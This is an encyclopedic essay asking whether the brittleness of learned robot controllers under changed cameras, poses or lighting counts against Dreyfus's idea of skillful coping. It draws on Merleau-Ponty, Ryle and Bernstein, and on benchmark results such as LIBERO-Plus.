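# Brittleness of learned robot controllers as evidence against skillful coping

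## Skillful coping, learned controllers and the argument from brittleness

Skillful coping is the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's term for fluent, unreflective bodily activity that responds directly to what a situation calls for, such as driving in traffic or chopping an onion. Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of artificial intelligence, took such activity to be the basis of human intelligence and thought philosophers had greatly overrated deliberation. Robots with controllers trained on data, rather than written by hand, now do things that look like coping. They fold laundry and trot over rough ground with an ease that earlier machines seldom had. Yet many of these controllers fail after a change that a person would barely notice, such as a camera shifted on its mount. Some critics take this brittleness to show that the fluency was only apparent. Whether they are right depends partly on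 what coping requires and partly on how the robots' failures compare with those of people, since expert drivers also crash.

### Skillful coping

Stuart Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, describes an experienced driver who leaves a freeway by a curved off-ramp slightly too fast. Her foot lifts off the accelerator and puts the right pressure on the brake, and "What must be done, simply is done." She responds to this bend and this road surface without reading the speedometer, recalling a rule or weighing braking against easing off, and afterwards she may be unable to say what she did.

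Stuart Dreyfus, an applied mathematician, and his brother Hubert described five stages in learning a skill such as driving. A novice follows rules, such as shifting to second gear when the speedometer needle reaches ten. An advanced beginner also uses cues like the sound of a straining engine, and a competent driver chooses a plan that determines which of these rules and cues to attend to. A proficient driver sees at once that the car is going too fast but must still decide what to do, while an expert responds without having to decide.

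In *Intelligence without representation*, Hubert Dreyfus (2002) argued from such cases that skilled action needs no mental representation of its goal, meaning an inner description of the state of affairs the action is meant to bring about. He was following the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty. An expert tennis player absorbed in a match feels her arm go up and the racket move to the right angle. Sensing whether the stroke is getting closer to what fits the moment or further from it is enough to guide her. The stroke has a goal only in the thin sense that it can succeed or fail. Dreyfus borrowed Merleau-Ponty's comparison with a soap bubble, in which each bit of soap responds to local forces and the film forms a sphere, though nothing in it aims at a sphere.

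Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, count walking down a crowded sidewalk as expertise, along with nursing and baseball, so a robot that did not cope skillfully in this sense would lack something most adults have. They also insist that the claim about experts is conditional: when things are proceeding normally, experts do what normally works, but in a sufficiently novel situation they fall back on rules and calculation, as a beginner would.

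How much experts still rely on rules is disputed. In *Skillful coping with and through technologies*, Coeckelbergh (2018) distinguishes a strong view, that experts use no rules when they do what they are good at, from a weaker view, that they use both rules and implicit know-how, depending on the situation. He reads Hubert Dreyfus as holding the strong view. The argument from brittleness is compatible with either view, because it concerns the range of situations in which a skill works rather than what goes on inside the skilled agent.

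### Learned controllers

The Dreyfus brothers' older criticism of artificial intelligence had an easier target, since many early programs manipulated symbols according to explicit rules, much like the novice the brothers describe. Their essay in *Daedalus* contrasts that tradition with a rival one, whose researchers saw the computer as a medium for modeling the brain and took learning, rather than problem solving, as their paradigm of intelligence. Learned controllers belong to the second tradition. No engineer writes down what the robot should do at each moment, so the complaint that the machine merely follows rules loses most of its force. Hubert Dreyfus thought that simulated neural networks share crucial structural features with human skill, because past experience changes the strength of their connections instead of being stored as memories to look up, though he doubted that a network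 without a body would generalize as people do. A critic who denies that such a system copes needs another argument, and the obvious place to look for one is the system's behavior.

A learned controller, or policy, is a function, fitted by training, that maps a robot's sensor readings to its next movements. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the usual formal description. At time *t*, the policy receives an observation *oₜ*, made up of camera images and joint sensor readings, and sometimes a verbal instruction *l*, and predicts the next *k* actions. One can write this as p(aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₖ | oₜ, l), the probability of each possible sequence of actions given the observation and the instruction. The robot carries out some or all of the predicted actions, reads its sensors again, and repeats the cycle.

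White, in *Hubert Dreyfus*, recalls Dreyfus's example of a mime who copies the motions of dribbling a basketball. However good the copy, real dribbling requires the hand to respond to the give of the ball and the bounce of the floor. A robot that replayed a recorded movement would be in the mime's position. A learned controller does not seem to be, because each movement depends on what its sensors register at that moment.

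The tutorial *Robot Learning* (Capuano, Pascal and colleagues, 2025) treats two methods for learning a controller as the foundations of the field: behavior cloning, which learns by imitation, and reinforcement learning, which learns from reward.

Behavior cloning trains a controller to reproduce a demonstrator's recorded actions by supervised learning, which fits a function to examples that pair an input with the desired output. Suppose a person steers a robot arm by remote control and puts a cube into a bowl fifty times. Each recording pairs camera images with arm movements, and training adjusts the network until an image of the cube yields roughly the movement the person made. Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026) report in *LeRobot* that as few as fifty real demonstrations can be enough to train a well-performing controller of one popular single-task design, but that it needs retraining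 whenever the experimental conditions change. Engineers also use cloning on a much larger scale to train vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. They usually start with a network already trained on images and text, and train it further on recordings of robots.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The designers define a reward, the robot tries different actions, usually in a simulator, and training makes the actions that score well more likely. A simulated four-legged robot might gain points for moving forward and lose points for falling, and after many attempts it develops a gait. Formally, the controller maximizes the average, over attempts, of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one time step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The designers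 don't specify walking in this sum, but they hope that walking is the best way to make it large.

The two sources can be combined, and Cadene and colleagues describe methods that add human corrections to reward-based training on a real robot. But Hoffmann and Patni (2025), in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, think it matters whether a robot has acted for itself. They compare a robot that learns from remote-control recordings with a kitten in a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. In each pair of kittens raised in the dark, one walked around an arena and its movements pulled the other along on a trolley, so both received similar visual stimulation. Only the kittens that had walked later guided their paws by sight and avoided an apparent drop. Hoffmann and Patni concede that the robot has an advantage over the passive kitten, since its recordings can include the motor commands as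 well as the images. The analogy proves little about robots by itself, but a cloned controller does learn from the results of another agent's choices, without data on what its own choices would have led to.

### Brittleness

Brittleness is a large loss of performance after a change that leaves the task much the same by ordinary human standards. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), a comparison of open robot models, tests for it by altering such things as the camera's viewpoint, the lighting or the layout of objects while keeping the meaning of the task fixed. But a change that seems minor to a person can be a major one for a controller. The position of a camera across the room is irrelevant to a person putting a cup on a plate, but if a controller sees only through that camera, moving it changes how every point in the image relates to the places the arm must reach.

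The argument draws on four kinds of failure. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a controller was trained on and those it meets in use, and performance can drop sharply when the controller is sensitive to that difference. Compounding error is the growth of small mistakes over time, because each one leads to situations that the training data did not cover. An adversarial perturbation is a small disturbance found by deliberately searching for one that makes the controller fail. A reward-exploiting gait is a way of moving that scores highly on the training reward but is not the locomotion the designers wanted. Such a gait fits the definition of brittleness only loosely, since it can appear without any change in the surroundings, but it raises the same suspicion that the controller scores well without having the skill.

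### The argument

Set out in premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Whoever copes skillfully with a task handles a wide range of unrehearsed variations in it.
2. Learned controllers fail under small variations in their tasks.
3. These failures differ in kind from those of human experts, so they cannot be excused as experts' lapses are.

Therefore, learned controllers do not cope skillfully.

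The case for the opening premise is that a skill has to work in situations that vary. No two off-ramps are quite alike, and the same ramp is different in the rain. Stuart Dreyfus remarks that any skill domain holds more situations than anyone could name or precisely define, which is why no instructor can list them for the learner. A skill that covered only rehearsed situations would hardly ever apply. But it would be too strong to claim that a skilled person handles every variation. Rousse and Dreyfus mention drivers who are experts at home but must constantly remind themselves which way to turn in a country where traffic keeps to the other side. The premise is therefore limited to "a wide range" of variations, and this leaves a gap in the argument. The conclusion follows only if the variations that defeat the robots fall inside the range that coping requires. Calling them small suggests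 that they do, but a critic still has to show it.

The second premise rests on experiments. For example, *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the success rate of a model called w²VLA fell by 78.8 points, to 9.8 percent, when only the camera's pose changed. The premise also generalizes over many systems that fail in different places and to different degrees, and *IndustrialVLA-Bench* found that a model's rank on the unaltered task does not reliably predict its robustness. The argument therefore applies at most to controllers that resemble those tested, not to every controller that could be trained.

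Without the third premise, the argument would treat any failure under varied conditions as showing that coping is absent. It would then imply that humans do not cope either, since good drivers misjudge bends and good pianists lose their place. The critic therefore needs a principled difference between a tired driver's lapse and a robot hand that closes on empty air because a camera has moved a few centimeters. The robot's failure looks more foolish, but that alone does not establish such a difference.

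The argument from brittleness depends on the assumption that a robot's behavior is relevant to whether it copes skillfully. Some philosophers think coping is a matter of how acting feels from the inside, which no behavior could settle.

### Three possible conclusions

People who agree that learned controllers are brittle may still disagree about what follows. On the strongest reading of the argument, handling variation is part of what coping is, so a controller that clearly cannot do it does not cope, however well it performs in familiar conditions. This reading holds only if coping always involves handling variation and the robots fail for lack of skill rather than because a sensor or motor failed.

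A more cautious critic can treat brittleness as evidence against coping. A system that does not cope is more likely to fail in these ways than one that does, so such failures should lower one's confidence that a controller copes. How much they should lower it depends on how often genuine copers fail in similar ways. Other observations may count in the controller's favor, such as a smooth recovery when somebody pushes the arm off course.

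Brittleness may also show only that a controller's skill is narrow, real but confined to a limited range of conditions. Hubert Dreyfus allowed for something similar. In an example of his that White discusses, a tennis player learns to chop at the ball and never acquires a forehand. On Dreyfus's account she can still become an expert, as long as she keeps responding intuitively with the best possible chop. So for Dreyfus a skill can have large gaps and still count as coping. The example does not settle the robot's case, because the player is limited in her strokes, while a robot is often limited in the conditions it can tolerate.

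Deciding between these conclusions requires separating competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a given test under that test's constraints. A robot arm that misses a cup after someone moves its camera may lack a general ability to grasp cups. Or it may have that ability but be unable to use it with the camera moved, as a good driver might be unable to stay in her lane while wearing someone else's glasses.

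## Does skillful coping require adapting to new conditions?

The first premise of the argument is that anyone who copes skillfully with a task can handle a wide range of unrehearsed variations in it. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had a similar thought in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), where they asked how much of everyday intelligence a neural network could capture. They saw generalization as the main difficulty. A network generalizes if, after training on examples that pair inputs of a certain type with an output, it gives the same output for new inputs of that type. After training on enough pictures of mugs, for example, it should recognize a mug that was not among them.

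### Generalizing on the designer's terms

Engineers of the time tried to make networks generalize sensibly by limiting in advance which functions they could learn. They called the permitted functions the hypothesis space. With enough examples, only one function in the space fits them all, and the network then gives the answers its designer considers right. Dreyfus and Dreyfus accepted this approach for toy problems, where nobody disputes what a reasonable generalization would be. But they argued that in real situations, much of human intelligence lies in generalizing in ways that suit the context. In their view, a restricted network shows only "the intelligence built into it by the designer for that context" and lacks the common sense to adapt to other contexts.

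This passage makes two complaints, one about credit and one about range. The first is that if the designer chose which generalizations were possible, the designer deserves the credit for the good ones. That would be true even of a network that never failed, so no experiment on brittleness bears on it. The same reasoning could also deny people credit for their own generalizations, because they did not choose the structure of their brains. Dreyfus and Dreyfus themselves suggest that a network might need the brain's size, architecture and initial connections to share our sense of an appropriate generalization, so built-in restrictions can't be a fault in themselves. The complaint that matters for the premise is the one about range, that the network's restrictions suit a single context while ours let us manage in many.

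The brothers also consider what counts as "the same type". They remark that the sequence puzzles on intelligence tests have more than one possible answer, and that most people agree on one because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. For example, someone who continues 2, 4, 8 with 14 instead of 16 may have made no mistake, since adding 2, then 4, then 6 fits the numbers as well as doubling does. A network's designer likewise has a particular definition of the type in mind, and may say that the network has failed to generalize when it gives an unexpected answer. One could equally say that the network was using a different definition all along, and that the new input was the first to reveal the difference.

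Training can check a function only on the examples x₁, …, xₙ. Two functions f and g may satisfy f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ) for every i and still differ at some new input x, and the examples give no reason to prefer f's value at x to g's. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) argued in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* that a network has so many adjustable parameters that even tens of thousands of correct cases do not determine them all. Two networks that start from different initial connections may therefore agree on every training case and disagree completely on new ones. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suspected that the reported successes of the time came from training many networks and publicizing the one that happened to do best on some additional cases.

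Human experts, by contrast, tend to agree about what a given situation calls for, even though each has met different cases in a different order. Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that this is because beginners who learn the same rules come to have somewhat similar brains, and later experience doesn't make those brains diverge very far. They proposed training networks in the same sequence, from rules to experience, but admitted that nobody knew how to do this.

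The point about types matters for brittleness because people judge whether a changed task is still the same one. Suppose that in every demonstration a red cup stood just left of a blue plate. Someone moves the cup to the right of the plate, and the robot arm reaches for the empty spot on the left. Its trainers wanted it to reach for the cup, but the demonstrations fit "reach to the left of the plate" equally well, and the arm is consistent if the task is defined that way.

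This only partly helps a defender of the robot. When somebody in a kitchen wants the cup, the situation calls for picking it up, and an arm that sorts situations in its own consistent way will still miss this. But the example changes the explanation of the failure. The arm may never have acquired the skill of picking up cups, so we can't conclude that it lost the skill under difficult conditions.

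### The tank story

The 1992 article illustrates the point about types with a now-famous story. In the early days of the perceptron, one of the first neural networks, the army decided to train a network to recognize tanks partly hidden in a wood. Researchers photographed the wood with and without tanks sticking out from behind the trees. The trained network could tell the two sets apart, even in pictures kept out of training, but it failed completely on pictures taken later in the same wood. Somebody eventually noticed that the researchers had taken the pictures without tanks on a cloudy day and those with tanks on a sunny day, so the network had learned to distinguish woods with shadows from woods without them.

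This probably never happened. Dreyfus and Dreyfus introduced it as a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus told it nearly word for word without that qualification in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, published the same year as their version, as Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015). Neither version gives a source. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, collects many retellings, which differ on the decade, whose tanks they were and whether the photographs were taken from the ground or the air. In some versions the tanks were photographed under cloudy skies, and in one the photographs differed in how the film had been developed.

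The most likely origin of the tank story is a question from an audience member. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about 50 years earlier on training a network to detect tanks. After the talk, he suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. According to the essay, he did not claim that anyone confirmed this. In a 1964 paper, Kanal and Randall also described a real army project on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports, and neither he nor the paper mentions this kind of failure.

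An invented case can still illustrate how a set of examples leaves open what a network will learn from it, but it can't show how often networks go wrong like this, or how badly. The tank essay also reports a real failure that was less dramatic but still serious. In 2011 Torralba and Efros took a program that had learned to recognize cars in one large collection of photographs and tested it on the cars in another. Its accuracy fell from 57 to 36 percent.

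The story also makes for an uneven comparison with people, because a recruit sorting the same photographs would already know that armies care about tanks. Someone who had never heard of tanks, and knew only that the two piles differed in some way, might well pick out the weather too. Dreyfus and Dreyfus could accept this, since they thought a network would need human socialization, as well as a brain's structure, to share our sense of what matters. But then the story is little evidence about adapting to new conditions, because the network's trouble began with what it lacked before training.

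### Grounds from human skill

The premise needs support from accounts of how people act skillfully, because if the only reason for believing it were a complaint about neural networks, the argument would come close to assuming its conclusion. Merleau-Ponty gives the best-known example in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945). An experienced organist can play an organ that is new to him, with more or fewer keyboards than his own and with the stops (the controls that select sets of pipes) in different places. He needs about an hour of practice before he can perform his program. During that hour he sits on the bench, tries the pedals, pulls out the stops and "settles into the organ as one settles into a house", rather than behaving like someone drawing up a plan.

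Merleau-Ponty uses the example to rule out two accounts of skill. On a mechanical account, the organist's skill is a set of reflexes that link each note in the score to a movement toward a particular place. An hour is too short to replace them all one by one. On an intellectual account, the organist studies the new layout and memorizes where everything is, but he does not behave that way on the bench. Merleau-Ponty concludes that the skill belongs to the body, which takes the measure of the instrument directly. Earlier in the same chapter of *Phenomenology of Perception*, he argues that learning gives a person the power to respond to "situations of a certain general form", rather than joining particular movements to particular stimuli. These situations may differ widely, and the person may sometimes respond with a different part of the body.

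The example supports the premise better than it supports Merleau-Ponty's explanation. If experts can adapt to an unfamiliar organ, their skill is not tied to the arrangement on which they learned it. It does not follow that only a living body could have such a skill, because Merleau-Ponty rejects only two of the possible alternatives. A system might learn some features that all organs share and then adjust quickly to the rest. The evidence is also secondhand, because Merleau-Ponty takes the example from a book on habit by Chevalier. He does not say who the organist was or how well he played after his hour of practice.

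In *Intelligence without representation*, Hubert Dreyfus describes smaller adjustments in terms of maximal grip, the body's tendency to keep adjusting until it has the best hold it can get on a situation. A gallery visitor steps back from a large painting until she can see the whole without losing the detail, and someone who picks up a hammer shifts his fingers until it sits well in the hand. Both find the right position by feel, as the tennis player does with her stroke. According to White, Dreyfus uses the idea to show how people can attend to the particulars of a situation with little or no help from concepts.

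Maximal grip gives a reason to expect skilled people to handle variation, since a person who can correct her position from wherever she is does not need to have rehearsed every starting point. But a visitor looking at a painting already knows what it is to see one well. The account explains how she reaches a good view from many places in the room. It does not explain what happens when the situation is so strange that she has no sense of better and worse.

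Gilbert Ryle, an English philosopher who had no interest in defending Merleau-Ponty, arrived at a similar view of skill in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Merely habitual performances, he argued, are copies of earlier ones, as when a child recites the multiplication table. A person with an intelligent capacity modifies each performance in the light of the last, because she is still learning. His example of a soldier on a rifle range is the most useful one here. A single bull's-eye may be luck. To find out whether the soldier can shoot, one has to see whether he stays on or near the mark when the wind picks up, the distance changes or the target starts to move. (Ryle and Merleau-Ponty use the word "habit" in almost opposite ways. What Merleau-Ponty calls habit, such as the organist's command of his instrument, Ryle would call an intelligent capacity.)

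Ryle's requirement is stricter than the premise, because he also expects each attempt to be shaped by earlier ones. Engineers usually stop adjusting a controller's network once training ends, so one attempt doesn't affect the next. A strict follower of Ryle could therefore deny such a controller any intelligent capacity, however many conditions it handled, and its brittleness would be irrelevant. The argument from brittleness requires only the rifle-range test.

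In *On Dexterity and Its Development*, written in the 1940s, the Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein defined dexterity as the ability to find a movement that solves whatever motor problem arises, even an unforeseen one, and to do so correctly, quickly, economically and resourcefully. A runner crossing rough country needs much more dexterity than a sprinter on a smooth track, even though the two may move their legs in much the same way. For Bernstein, dexterity lies in how movements fit their surroundings, so studying the movements alone cannot reveal it.

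### How wide must the range be?

These accounts agree that skill involves handling situations one has not rehearsed, but none specifies how many, or how different from the rehearsed ones they may be. Merleau-Ponty speaks of situations of "a certain general form" but does not explain how to tell when a situation no longer has that form. Ryle's soldier must allow for the wind, but Ryle does not say whether he must also be able to shoot with his other hand. Every learned controller handles some variation, even if only a few millimeters in a cup's position, and every person fails in some situations. The gap in the argument therefore remains, because a premise that requires "a wide range" can exclude almost anything or almost nothing, depending on how one reads the phrase.

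On a weak reading, coping requires handling variation within a practiced activity, with familiar equipment in a familiar kind of place. White gives the example of a basketball player who deals with asphalt instead of hardwood, a slightly sloping court, or a ball that loses some of its bounce in the cold. Ryle's rifle range and maximal grip also fit this reading, as does the 1992 article, in which Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe surgeons, teachers and business people who cope almost effortlessly with situations that are "hardly novel" but not identical to any they have met before. Like Rousse and Dreyfus, they make an exception for entirely novel situations. Gehrman and Schwenkler, in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, find a similar exception for difficult or unfamiliar circumstances elsewhere in Hubert Dreyfus's work. So for Dreyfus, a person who stops coping in strange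 conditions can still be an expert in ordinary ones.

The weak reading would exclude a robot that replays a recorded movement, a robot arm that misses the cup when the cup has been moved a few inches, and a child who can play one tune by rote but gets lost if she has to start in the middle. It excludes hardly anyone we would ordinarily call skilled.

On a middle reading, skillful coping also requires adapting to new instruments and new settings. The organist is the clearest support for this reading, and *Phenomenology of Perception* has other examples. A driver used to her car goes through a narrow opening without comparing its width with the car's. A person getting used to a stick touches a few things with it and soon knows what lies within its reach. Merleau-Ponty sums up habit as our power of "appropriating fresh instruments". Bernstein's runner also supports this reading if he has never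 crossed that kind of rough country.

But the organist's flexibility has limits. The new organ has its stops in other places, but the notes on each keyboard still run from low to high. If the keys had been scrambled, an hour of practice would not have been nearly enough. In the same pages, Merleau-Ponty discusses a typist whose knowledge is "in the hands" and who may be unable to say where any letter is. On a keyboard with the letters rearranged, she would probably be slow for weeks. If the middle reading required her to adapt within an hour, it would exclude one of Merleau-Ponty's own examples of bodily skill. It should therefore require adaptation only to changes that leave the core of the skill intact, and it needs a way to identify that core.

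Skillful coping does not seem to require the ability to adapt to every context, though two texts can be read that way. The end of the 1988 article comes closest, since it demands the common sense to adapt to other contexts "as a truly human intelligence would", and Bernstein's definition of dexterity refers to whatever problem arises. But dexterity comes in degrees, and a person can have a fair amount of it without being able to solve every motor problem. The 1988 passage is about human intelligence as a whole, which is different from a particular skill. A person who has never sailed can use a good deal of common sense when she first steps into a boat, but this does not show that she can sail, and a sailor who is helpless in a kitchen can still sail. Dreyfus and Dreyfus seem to have recognized the difference. Their 1992 article is pessimistic about general intelligence but leaves open the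 possibility that neural networks will achieve expertise in isolated domains such as chess, which would make no sense if expertise required adapting to every context.

The strong reading would also exclude every human expert, including the drivers whom Rousse and Dreyfus count as experts at home but not abroad. So the critic's premise can be true only on the weak or the middle reading.

The weak reading of the premise, which is the best supported, is enough for many of the failures that critics cite. If a controller learned to clear a table and fails when the cup is in a new place or the lamp is brighter, it fails within the activity it practiced. Moving the camera is harder to classify. For a robot with only one camera, this may be less like seeing a cup from a new angle than like sitting down at a new organ. If so, the critic needs the middle reading.

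The middle reading allows for practice, but the usual tests give the robot none. The controller w²VLA, which did so badly after its camera moved, had no equivalent of the organist's hour on the new organ. A fairer test would let a controller practice under the new conditions and measure how much practice it needed. It might not need much, since fifty demonstrations are sometimes enough for training and a person could record that many in an afternoon. The critic can still reply that the organist adjusts by himself, while the robot depends on somebody to notice the problem, record new demonstrations and run the training again. And if the robot has to learn the whole task afresh, it is not applying its old skill to new conditions as the organist does. One way to measure whether it carries over its old skill is to compare how many demonstrations an experienced controller and an untrained one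 need.

Even on the weak reading, a dispute about types can start again. The critic says that the robot failed within the activity it had practiced, but the recordings do not determine what that activity was. It may have been putting cups on plates, or putting this cup on this plate under this lamp. The critic's best answer is that the claim of skill determines the range of conditions to test. Someone who says that the robot can put cups on plates has to accept tests with other cups, plates and lamps, because the words ordinarily cover those. They could avoid these tests by claiming only that the robot can do so under the conditions in the recordings, but that is far less than its fluent movements led people to believe.

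## Failure when conditions differ from training

We can't tell from recordings alone which activity a controller has learned, but experiments can help. An engineer changes one feature of the scene, keeps everything else the same, and counts how often the robot still succeeds. If it fails more often when the lamp is dimmer, its success depended on the lamp's brightness. Most of these experiments take place in simulation, where a program can easily move a camera or repaint a wall thousands of times, and fewer use physical arms. Both kinds have revealed large failures, though their size depends heavily on the change and the controller.

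### How training produces shortcuts

For many controllers, behavior cloning means finding a function f that minimizes the sum of ‖f(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖², where oᵢ is a recorded observation and aᵢ is the demonstrator's movement at that moment. f can lower this sum by using any image feature that helps predict the movement, whether or not the demonstrator paid attention to that feature. A cup's usual location can therefore predict the movement as well as the cup itself, and a network may learn to use the location more easily. Reinforcement learning can have the same problem when every attempt takes place under the same conditions.

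In 2020 the computer scientist Robert Geirhos and his colleagues popularized the term "shortcut learning" for this tendency in neural networks. They define a shortcut as a rule that works on the standard test but fails under more demanding conditions, like the one in the tank story, whether or not that story is true. The standard test doesn't expose the shortcut because the test cases usually come from the same source as the training examples and share their accidental regularities.

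A less obvious shortcut involves the position of the camera. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, explain why controllers come to depend on it. An image shows where things are relative to the camera, but most vision-language-action models output movements relative to the robot's base. Converting one into the other requires a rotation R:

Δp(base) = R · Δp(camera)

Here Δp is the change in the hand's position. The controller never receives R as an input. If the camera doesn't move during training, R is constant and the network can encode it in its weights. If someone then turns the camera, R changes but the weights do not. A 15-degree error in R would make a single uncorrected reach of 30 centimeters end about 8 centimeters from its target. A controller that uses new camera images during the reach can correct some of this error, but those images are unlike any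 in its training.

### LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that many later papers have adopted. It is based on LIBERO, a collection of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Several recent models succeed at these tasks more than 95 percent of the time. Fei and colleagues tested ten vision-language-action models while changing seven things, one at a time: the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, the image quality and the layout of the objects. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model succeeded.

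| Model | Unaltered | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Image noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, all tasks together | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 83.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
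| π₀ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π₀-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 39.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 |

Moving the camera lowered the ten models' average success rate by 62 percentage points and changing the starting pose lowered it by 60, while a new background lowered it by 23. The success rate of π₀, a widely used model from the company Physical Intelligence, fell from 94.2 percent to 15.8 percent when the camera moved and to 6.6 percent when the arm started in a different pose. Under the same two changes, the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a refined version of the open model OpenVLA, fell from 97.1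 percent to 59.7 percent and 37.2 percent, respectively.

Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest were large. The camera could move to twice its original distance or swing far around the scene. In other trials it only turned on the spot, by 2 to 10 degrees. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) report these cases separately, also in simulation, in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They tested π₀.₅, the successor to π₀, with its wrist camera switched off. It succeeded in 91.1 percent of trials with the scene camera in its usual place, 45.7 percent when the camera had turned slightly and 1.1 percent when its distance had changed. So a change that most people would call small halved the success rate, but the largest drops came from bigger changes.

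The results for the starting pose are harder to excuse. Fei and colleagues shifted the arm's initial joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5, or roughly 6 to 29 degrees if the unit is the radian. People reaching for a cup rarely start with their hand in exactly the same place, and they would find it odd to call a new starting point a new task.

Real kitchens also differ from training in several ways at once. To see how changes combine, Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each pair drawn from six kinds of change. They measured a covariance among the successful trials, which is negative exactly when each change removes a larger fraction of successes with the other present than without it. The covariance was consistently negative, so tests that alter one thing at a time probably make controllers look more robust than they would be in ordinary use.

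### Which cues the controllers used

A low score shows that something the controller needed has changed but does not identify it, so Fei and colleagues ran several more simulated tests to find out what it was.

In some trials, Fei and colleagues added unfamiliar objects to the scene, and in others they moved the object the arm was supposed to pick up. Five of the models, including π₀, did nearly as well with the extra objects as without them, but their success rates dropped sharply when the target had moved. Fei and colleagues concluded that the models had learned where the target usually was instead of what it looked like, much like the imaginary arm that kept reaching to the left of the plate.

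The models performed fairly well with reworded instructions because they made little use of instructions at all, which is a more serious fault than sensitivity to wording. When OpenVLA-OFT received no instruction, its success hardly changed on one group of tasks, which differ in the object to be picked up, and fell substantially only on the longest tasks. The scene alone was apparently enough to indicate which task was due. Fei and colleagues then swapped the target, so that an arm that had learned to pick up the alphabet soup in a certain scene now had to pick up the tomato sauce nearby. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all of the trials they examined, the arm still fetched the original object.

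In the third test, blacking out every camera image reduced success almost to zero, so the models were not just replaying memorized movements. When only the scene camera was blacked out and the wrist camera still worked, three models succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 percent of trials. The wrist camera gives a close view of the hand and the object, and this view changes little when the lighting does. It also helps to explain the two figures for OpenVLA-OFT in the table. After the scene camera moved, the model succeeded in 59.7 percent of trials with a wrist camera and 16.8 percent without one.

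A wrist camera protects a controller only while the camera itself stays in place. Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) found in *AnyCamVLA* that moving the wrist camera 3 centimeters can halve the success rate. On LIBERO's longest tasks, π₀.₅ averaged a 28.6 percent success rate when the wrist camera had moved, compared with 49.0 percent when the scene camera had moved.

Most of the controllers receive a report of the arm's position as well as images, but Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *LIBERO-RIG* that they barely use the report. When the researchers added random errors to it in simulation, average success was 93.1 percent, compared with 93.2 percent before. For OpenVLA-OFT, even a completely corrupted report made no difference on one group of tasks. The controllers seem to locate the arm from the images instead. By contrast, errors of 2 centimeters in the position that the arm's motor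 system used reduced success from 96.0 to 47.0 percent, because they made the arm move wrongly.

### Changes that do less harm

The same experiments also contain considerable evidence in the controllers' favor. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 4.7 points when the background changed, and π₀ lost 14.8 when Fei and colleagues blurred its images or added fog to them. Cui and colleagues altered only the robot's own equipment, in five steps of increasing severity, over 881,500 simulated trials. At the mildest step, where a camera mount might twist by 2 degrees or the arm's base might shift by a centimeter, average success fell from 93.2 to 91.4 percent. It fell to 76.7 percent at the middle step and 50.9 percent at the last, where the camera could turn by 25 degrees. Critics who say that learned controllers fail under small variations would therefore need to specify how small, since the smallest ones barely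 reduce success.

Models from 2026 do better on LIBERO-Plus overall, but many still have trouble when the camera is moved. Fei and colleagues made the final benchmark somewhat harder than the original set of trials by removing the altered tasks that most models could solve. π₀ scores 53.6 percent on this final version. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports 86.7 percent for a model trained only on the unaltered tasks, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 percent. With moved cameras, however, the two models score only 58.1 and 60.9 percent. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) describes an even more uneven model. It succeeds in 73.5 percent of trials from a new starting pose, compared with 6.0 percent for π₀, but in only 41.5 percent of trials with a moved camera.

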